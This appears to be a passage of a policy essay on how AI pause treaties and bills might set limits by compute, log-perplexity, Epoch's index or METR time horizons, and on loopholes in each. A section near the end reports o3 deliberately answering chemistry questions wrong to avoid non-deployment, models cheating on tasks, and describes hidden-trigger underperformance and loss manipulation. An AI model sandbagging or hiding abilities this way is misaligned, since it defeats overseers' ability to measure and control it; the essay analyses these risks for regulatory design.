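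The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Much of the spread comes from one family, Llama 3.1, which implies a twentyfold annual improvement, a result the researchers themselves distrust. The other two families give fourfold and fivefold, or about two years for GPT-4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate than both. It takes the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far and averages their trends, using weights the analyst chose by judgement.

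| Assumed rate | Compute halves every | GPT-4's ability under 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier figure | 8 months | 35 months | 88 months |
| 3× a year, as Scher and colleagues assume | 7.6 months | 33 months | 84 months |
| 6× a year, Ho and colleagues | 4.6 months | 20 months | 51 months |
| 60× a year, MIRI | 2 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| First row, slowed to a quarter by research limits | 32 months | 141 months | 353 months |

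A rate of three to six times a year seems best supported, since several methods give results in or near that range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of tasks that models can complete, a measure that includes gains from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns against trusting the specific numbers, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

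In the first four rows of the table, the compute needed to match GPT-4's ability was below 10²⁴ FLOP well before the end of 2026. If the treaty took effect today, inspectors could approve a new model at GPT-4's level or above. The treaty is therefore probably looser than the 2023 letter if "more powerful" means more capable, though it is stricter if the phrase means more compute.

To hold ability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years, which is below the level where the treaty now requires any permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than the previous best. They reject tests as the trigger for a pause, but would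 use a broad set of them here because measuring general progress doesn't require finding every danger. A limit on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, wouldn't need adjusting for these gains in efficiency.

Hardware limits also weaken over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at threefold annual progress, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips weakens in the same way. If a training run on those chips takes two years now, training an equally able model will take eight months next year and less than three months the year after. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the end point, when one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute limits would probably be useless.

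### Would progress continue under a cap?

These calculations assume that algorithms would improve as quickly under a pause as they did without one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt this. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested.

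Most of the remaining gain appears only in larger runs. When researchers replaced LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers, the type behind today's language models, the benefit grew with compute. In the team's experiments, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If future improvements also depend on scale, a cap would prevent developers from getting the full benefit. But the team's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a far larger model, so a treaty that set the limit there would still leave plenty of room for gains that depend on scale.

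Researchers might also change what they work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ability eventually stops rising once compute stops growing, but adds that developers with fixed compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest abilities had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry made models only 7.5 times more efficient. The larger figure also includes methods specific to one developer or model. A cap would therefore probably slow the most advanced models more than it slowed efforts to match their existing abilities with less compute. Those efforts are the bigger worry for a treaty meant to last decades.

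Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. Their treaty covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to approved techniques. They note that progress can also come in jumps, such as the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If research restrictions starting in March 2023 had slowed progress to a quarter of the eight-month rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have taken nearly 12 years to fall below the ceiling instead of three. The factor of four is an illustration, since nobody has tried such a ban. Restrictions that start now also can't undo the progress already made.

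AI systems may do some of that research. Tadepalli modelled what happens if AI improves AI while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress accelerated indefinitely in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. A treaty that lets people run existing models could therefore let them use AI for algorithm research around the clock. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict, so the risk under a cap is probably lower. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much. That was reasonable then, but Tadepalli notes that AI companies now report that AI is speeding up their research.

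### The gaps, and how drafters answer them

Developers can add a lot of ability in post-training without using much compute. GPT-5 scores far above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, yet its final training run used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Unlike the 2023 letter, the draft treaty clearly includes post-training, since its definition of a training run covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its 10²³ limit applies to older models. But both limits apply to each run, and the treaty doesn't specify whether several smaller runs on the same model count together. Aguirre would add the compute for fine-tuning to all the compute that went into the original model.

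A model can also do better if it uses more compute when answering, for instance by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and choosing the best. This requires no training, so a training limit can't stop it. Aguirre therefore proposes a second cap, on running speed, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. This cap applies to all the connected models in a system, so it would limit a team of 10,000 copies as well as a single very fast model.

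The draft treaty has no such cap. Inspectors would mainly check that companies were using their chips to run old models rather than train new ones. One way to ensure this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is far harder to check whether a running model is doing something dangerous. This is one of their arguments for stopping early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

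In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a lab spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The small model appears to be legal under the treaty's ceiling for new training, because generating the answers doesn't adjust any model's parameters. But inspectors would see the training data and could refuse to approve the method. Aguirre closes the gap by counting the large model's compute too, which brings the small model's total to just over 10²⁶ FLOP. His rule is logical but hard to apply, because a regulator would need to know where the training text came from, and a lot of text on the internet now comes from AI. He stops counting where a person has significantly changed the text, but people could disagree about what counts as significant.

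Splitting a run across several sites might hide it from inspectors, so the treaty's limit of 16 H100s applies to chips in the same place, chips with fast connections between them, and any chips networked to work together. Memory limits make it harder to train a large model across many small clusters, and the research rules cover methods for training outside monitored facilities. These provisions make a split run illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. In principle, 30 permitted clusters could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month, though it would take longer with slow connections between them.

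A developer could instead train ten specialist models just under the ceiling and send each question to the right one. The treaty's ceiling applies to each training run separately, so inspectors would have to notice the plan. Aguirre adds together the compute behind every model that contributes to an answer. Ten models of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each total 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far above the treaty's ceiling but under his own cap.

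Finally, people can disagree about which operations to count. A lab could make 20 trial runs of 10²³ FLOP each, discard the results, and use what it learned in a final run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The final run alone would be under the treaty's ceiling, but the whole project would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch counts only the final run when it compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, and thinks their order by compute would probably reverse if it included experiments. Aguirre leaves out discarded trials. The treaty includes large-scale searches for good training settings if they adjust a model's parameters, but it doesn't specify whether to add them to the final run.

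The treaty is clearer about low-precision arithmetic, which lets chips do more operations per second by using shorter numbers. Inspectors would count the actual operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by changing the number format.

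## Turning either line into a test score

A compute limit gets looser over time because developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computation. A limit on test scores avoids this because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, but it requires someone to choose a test. The main candidates are log-perplexity, which is a model's average error in predicting text; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number; and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

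### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the first of these on 22 November 2026 as a number that rival developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, how well a program predicts text should be a good guide to how much ability those techniques can harness.

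Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gives each token xᵢ a probability p(xᵢ) after reading everything before it. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, is

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N)].

Perplexity itself is eᴸ. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.77. A better model that gives the same words 0.25, 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.40. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks real-world performance.

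OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its internal source code that the models did not see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures and the abilities he associates with them. The third column converts each loss L into e⁻ᴸ, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What came with it |
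|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects it to change the field |

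These steps look small, but Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He therefore wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that nobody would cross until people can better understand and monitor the models. Because lower loss is better, crossing a loss limit means going below it.

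*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, collected the early replies. Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered perplexity a natural metric for limits. Her colleague, who posts as Tenobrus, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

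Loss is also more practical than most test scores because a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run at the limit. Developers can often forecast the final loss too, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 shortly after that run began.

### GPT-4 as 0.91

A drafter could use Pachocki's figures to rewrite the 2023 letter's demand as a ban on training any model with a loss below 0.91 on OpenAI's code sample. The demand would then include the number FLI left out, but the threshold would be an odd one.

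According to Mowshowitz, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. They score 125.8 and 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap more than three times as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The two have roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

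A limit at 0.91 would therefore treat GPT-5.2 as a borderline case, although no user would call it roughly as powerful as GPT-4. A lab with a pretrained model at 0.92 when the pause began could legally turn it into something far more capable than GPT-4. The gap between pretraining and post-training also made "training" ambiguous in the letter, but here the ambiguity is in the measurement, so a better definition of "training" won't remove it.

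The number also depends on the *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same line of code an overall probability of 1/16. The first model's tokeniser cuts the line into four tokens, so the model's loss per token is ln 16 / 4 = 0.69. The second's cuts it into three, for a loss of 0.92. The models predict the line equally well, but only the first breaks the limit by falling below 0.91.

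OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change of tokeniser might then explain some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. A drafter could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for every model.

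The choice of text is harder to fix. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the sample is private code. Other labs use their own data, so a limit of 0.91 couldn't be applied at Anthropic or Google until everyone agreed on a common sample. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparisons between models on the same sample are more precise, but the sample may still be unrepresentative.

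### The sudden fall of 2026

The curve also has an odd bend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how you fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

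How soon developers would reach a limit depends largely on which rate continues. They would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, given the small sample. gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research paying off at once. In that case, much of the fall would be OpenAI catching up and need not continue at the same speed. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone shows that another is better.

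Anthropic's numbers fit this account fairly well. The company published its own loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that this loss had also fallen faster in 2026. The speedup was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different data, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but each curve can still show a change of pace.

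Broad measures of ability showed no matching jump in early 2026. In a research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two sources of ability in different proportions over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

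### What a limit on loss would slow down

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 30 November 2026) estimates how much models improve when their loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained ten points in a year, models held at a fixed loss would still gain about five, so a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture, which suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear when nobody is trying to exploit it.

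He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if a limit on loss were in force. If labs were barred from pretraining, they would put more money and researchers into post-training, so progress might slow by less than half.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a related objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss. In Lorica's summary of the argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could use the wait to find better ways to train.

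The point about reinforcement learning is the more serious one, because a badly chosen limit could push developers towards the riskier method. But it doesn't rule out Pachocki's proposal, since he wants to combine loss with other measurements and acknowledges that loss doesn't fall when a model learns to reason at length. A limit at 0.91 would be a poor version of the 2023 letter's threshold if used alone, but as one condition among several, a limit on loss would at least stop developers from building ever stronger base models for post-training.

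### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index does include the effects of post-training. It starts from a table of models and benchmark scores with many gaps, because old models never took the new tests and new models often skip the old ones. The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer then searches for the ability and difficulty values that predict scores closest to the real ones in the table. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

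Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has 170, and both have a steepness of 0.1. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 40% | 1% |
| 169 | 98% | 48% |
| 174 | 99% | 60% |

The easy test clearly shows that the first model is weaker than the other two but barely separates those two from each other. Nearly all the difference between them shows up on the hard test. The abilities in the table are real values, rounded, and the first is GPT-4's. Epoch reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, about 48 points above GPT-4. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

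"More powerful than GPT-4" could be defined as "above 125.8 on Epoch's index". This is better than a limit on loss because GPT-5.2 is clearly over the line. The index also ranks every pair of models, including those where each is better at something. It can do so only because its formula assumes that all benchmarks measure one underlying ability. That assumption is least accurate for specialized models. Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B has 121 points (uncertainty range 103 to 128), so the rule would allow it even if it wrote better code than GPT-4.

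Uncertainty is a problem for ordinary models too. Leaving aside the model that fixes the scale at 130, the lowest-scoring model in the table whose whole range is above 125.8 is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 134. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a model scoring between 125.8 and 134 was over the limit. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 122, so a developer could also legally train a model better than the GPT-4 many customers were using.

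Scores can also shift when Epoch adds data or revises its method. Lorica gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, while Epoch's table from late 2025 gives 128 and 147. Such differences hardly matter to a researcher, but a legal limit would have to name one edition of the index. Otherwise, a model could become illegal because Epoch added test results for another developer's model.

Loss and the index measure different things, so they can show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score almost doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread with posts as late as November 2026, traces this to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling only in late 2025. OpenAI's progress on the index accelerated while its models' loss was nearly flat, and their loss then fell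 sharply in 2026 without a matching jump on the index. A regulator who relied on either measure alone would have missed one of these changes.

### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. A model's *time horizon* is the human completion time of software tasks that it solves with a probability of 50%. Researchers test a model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and read off where the curve passes one half. A simple version of the curve is

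P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, h the horizon and b the steepness. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the model should solve 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a two-hour task might take it five minutes.

METR measured a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-5.2 about 5.9, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Measurement then became harder because the strongest models exceeded the test's range or cheated. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's report on METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours had grown at that rate for nine months, the best model would now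 be at about 68 hours. But most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so 68 hours would be an extrapolation from a test that a model had almost completely solved.

A five-minute limit would also fall in an awkward part of the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so an AI's time horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement on GPT-4 could therefore look like a large one, and two models of nearly equal ability could land on opposite sides of a ten-minute limit.

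The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when comparing them.

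At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. METR's measure is therefore better suited to a rule about how fast models improve than to one about a fixed level of ability, but the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement both need a fixed level.

### Superintelligence on these scales

Loss can't measure superintelligence in FLI's sense because it doesn't compare models with people. Testing people on next-token prediction wouldn't help, since even weak language models do it better. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess about where abilities will change, but he doesn't know which abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart.

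Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. The floor is above zero because some of each text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would eliminate more than half of the error that training can still remove if the floor is 0.65, but less than a quarter if it is 0.50.

Epoch's index has no ceiling in principle, and people could take the tests and get scores too. But it can rank models only while some benchmark is hard enough to separate them. A human score would also depend on who took the tests. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that "human performance" is not a single value, because people's results on a task vary widely with their intelligence, knowledge and experience. FLI's "all humans" would require testing the world's best person at each task, and those people may not want to take part.

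FLI's phrase also covers essentially all cognitive tasks, while these tests cover only tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and Epoch hopes to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. A model could reach 250 points through mathematics and code while remaining mediocre at diplomacy.

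METR's measure compares AI with people most directly, but it needs people who can complete the tasks. Having three experts attempt each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 9,600 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, that is nearly a million dollars for 20 data points, and the models might solve all the tasks before the experts finished. ErnestScribbler notes that no human succeeded at some of METR's current tasks, so METR estimated their length by a rule of thumb. By FLI's description, superintelligence would do many things that no human can, and such tasks have no human completion time. For example, mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, so those years don't measure how long a proof takes a human.

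A legislator could still pick a number that seems safely below superintelligence, such as 180 points on Epoch's index, much as the MIRI treaty sets a compute ceiling with a safety margin. This would ban models much more capable than today's. It might be sensible, but people who signed the 2025 statement because they objected only to superintelligence may not want it.

### Scores that come too late or too low

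As with any rule based on results, a developer can easily exceed a score limit before it takes effect. Loss is the least prone of the three to this problem. Most benchmarks are of little use before post-training, because the model may not answer the questions. During reinforcement learning, a developer can test saved copies of the model at intervals and stop when one comes close to the limit. How often it must test depends on how fast the model is improving, which is hard to know beforehand.

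The score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. They can give it more time to reason, better tools, clearer instructions or several attempts. Epoch's table lists GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and one version of Claude with a budget of 59,000 tokens for thinking, so each score applies to a model at a particular setting. A model that falls just short of the limit when its developer tests it with 1,000 tokens of reasoning may score well over it for a customer who pays for 100,000.

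A high score is better evidence than a low one, because solving a hard problem without cheating shows that a model can do it, while a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. This does little harm for ordinary benchmarks, because developers want to look good and try hard to raise their scores. Under a pause, they would have an incentive to keep scores low. Without lying, a lab could stop looking for better prompts once its model had a score below the threshold.

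A developer could also cheat deliberately, by training a model to make mistakes unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which ran software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted.

Even loss is easy to raise without harming a model. Suppose the next token is one of three, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a model predicts exactly those. Its average loss is 0.64. If the developer takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to add up to one, the model predicts 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, and its loss rises to 0.74. Its first choice stays the same, so it can give the same answers, and anyone can quickly reverse the change. An inspector who knew the trick could try different rescalings and use the lowest loss. The inspector would have more trouble with a lab that left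 most code out of pretraining and taught the model to program afterwards.

The model itself may underperform if it has learned that a high score leads to consequences it would avoid. In an artificial test reported by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in September 2025, o3 found a document indicating that a model might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and then deliberately got some of the questions wrong. The experiment doesn't establish how often this happens in real evaluations, but a pause tied to scores would create much the same situation for every model near the limit. The cheating on METR's tasks later in 2026 also leaves testers unsure what a model can do. Counting a cheated task as a success may make the estimate of the model's horizon too long, and counting it as a failure may make it too short.

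Testers have some ways to find hidden ability. They can briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers, since a model usually learns to show a skill it already has much faster than it learns a new one. They can also compare the model's score with the one they would expect from its loss and training, and investigate if it is too low. Both methods require access to the model's parameters and training records, which developers rarely give outsiders. A score limit would therefore require inspectors inside the labs, much as a compute limit requires them inside data centres, and those inspectors would have to be good enough at elicitation to succeed even when the developer wants them to fail.

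## Limits on precursors, on pace and on distance from human ability

Compute ceilings and score limits forbid models above a fixed level, but some newer proposals set other kinds of limits. ControlAI's British bill restricts resources, skills and research that lead towards superintelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to limit how quickly AI improves, and OpenAI wants to limit how far AI gets ahead of people.

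### Resources and skills in the British bill

A *precursor* is something that a law restricts because it leads towards superintelligence, even if it does no harm by itself. ControlAI's draft bill names only one precursor resource, compute, meaning chips designed or set up mainly for AI work, though the Home Secretary could add others. The bill doesn't cap how much compute anyone may use, so a company could rent 100,000 chips. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one gets and, if known, what for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

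The rules on skills are much stricter. The draft lists four abilities whose growth suggests that a system is getting close to superintelligence.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | A modest case that might count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | Breaking into a badly protected router |
| Manipulation | Get people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm | Talking users out of their savings or their medication |
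| Acquiring money | Obtain enough funds to buy resources | Running a web shop and renting a server with the profit |
| High-risk technology | Design, make or procure technology that seriously endangers the public | Designing a drone heavy enough to injure someone |

A system has one of these skills only if it can use it *independently*, meaning without a person having meaningful control over the important steps. People may still take part nominally, or supply access and follow the system's directions. If someone types "get into this company's network" and an agent finds a weakness, writes the attack and gets in, the agent acted independently, because typing one sentence doesn't amount to control over those steps. A system would also be acting independently if a chemist made a poison by following its instructions. A security tester who chose every target and rewrote every attack would be in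 control, but the system would still have the skill if it were capable of doing the job alone, even if nobody ever let it try.

An AI system may legally have a skill, but deliberately producing a "material improvement" in that skill is an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". The Home Secretary may set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. Because the rule covers changes in a skill, training that raises a model's score on a hacking test from 5% to 20% could be a crime, while training that leaves a far more dangerous model at 90% would not be.

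The draft is less clear about what the improvement is measured against. A fine-tuned model can be compared with the model it started from, but a new model starts with random parameters and can't hack anything. Read literally, the draft would therefore treat nearly every competent new model as a material improvement. A court might instead compare the new model with the developer's previous one, or with the best one on the market. Strictly, the definition applies only to the section on precautions. The offences that carry a life sentence use the same phrase without defining it, though a court would presumably apply the same definition to them.

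A security company that trains a model to find holes in its clients' networks, with their permission, would have trouble complying with this rule. The model would also get better at breaking in without permission, and the bill rules out good intentions as a defence. Other developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the four skills, and manage abilities that are likely to transfer to those skills. Coding is the clearest example, because a model that can find a bug to fix it is close to being able to exploit it.

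The draft does contain one limit on the level of a skill. If the Home Secretary reasonably believes that a skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, an emergency direction can halt the work for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule. The Home Secretary can renew the direction after giving Parliament reasons.

### Do present models already count?

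At least some AI systems already have one of these four skills. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had the cyberattack skill on any reasonable reading. Under the bill, their developer could legally keep running them but could not set out to train a successor that hacks meaningfully better. In practice, the bill would set each developer's threshold at its own present level. This is harsher on a company that has fallen behind than the 2023 letter was, because the letter let everyone catch up with GPT-4, while the bill would make it a crime to deliberately catch up in these four skills.

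The bill also bans work towards certain research aims, which it calls *accelerants*, and this ban could affect coding models that help with AI research. The only accelerant it names is automated AI research and development, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of that work with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it chooses or materially influences the goals or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each important stage. Intentionally pursuing this aim carries the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence.

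Labs already hand much of their work to AI. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code and that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. These figures don't establish that Anthropic would be breaking the law, because the bill is concerned with who makes the decisions:

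- A programmer tells a model to write a data filter, specifies how it should work and reviews the code. This is legal.
- A researcher tells an agent to make training 5% cheaper and goes home. Overnight, the agent picks its own experiments and runs them. This is probably illegal.
- The same agent submits a plan before each stage, and the researcher clicks "approve" without reading it. This appears to be legal.
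- An agent devises and runs its own safety tests on a new model. This is probably illegal too, because the draft's list of AI research includes evaluation methods and testing.

The third case is a gap in the drafting, because the bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines skills but has no such wording for accelerants. The fourth is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI to make AI safer, since the bill doesn't exempt safety research. So the ban on automated research mostly excludes ordinary coding assistants but covers more independent research agents, unless somebody approves their plans.

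### The labs' own thresholds for automated research

AI companies also set thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, which list the abilities that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each set two such thresholds.

| Company | One threshold | The other |
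|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Anthropic | Can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's job at the company | Roughly two years' growth in effective compute within one year |
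| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Some of these thresholds compare AI with a human worker and others measure the speed of progress, but none depends on whether a person approves the work. If AI made research five times as fast while humans approved every stage, OpenAI would have reached its upper threshold without committing the British offence. If an unsupervised agent did mediocre research, OpenAI would have committed the offence without reaching the threshold.

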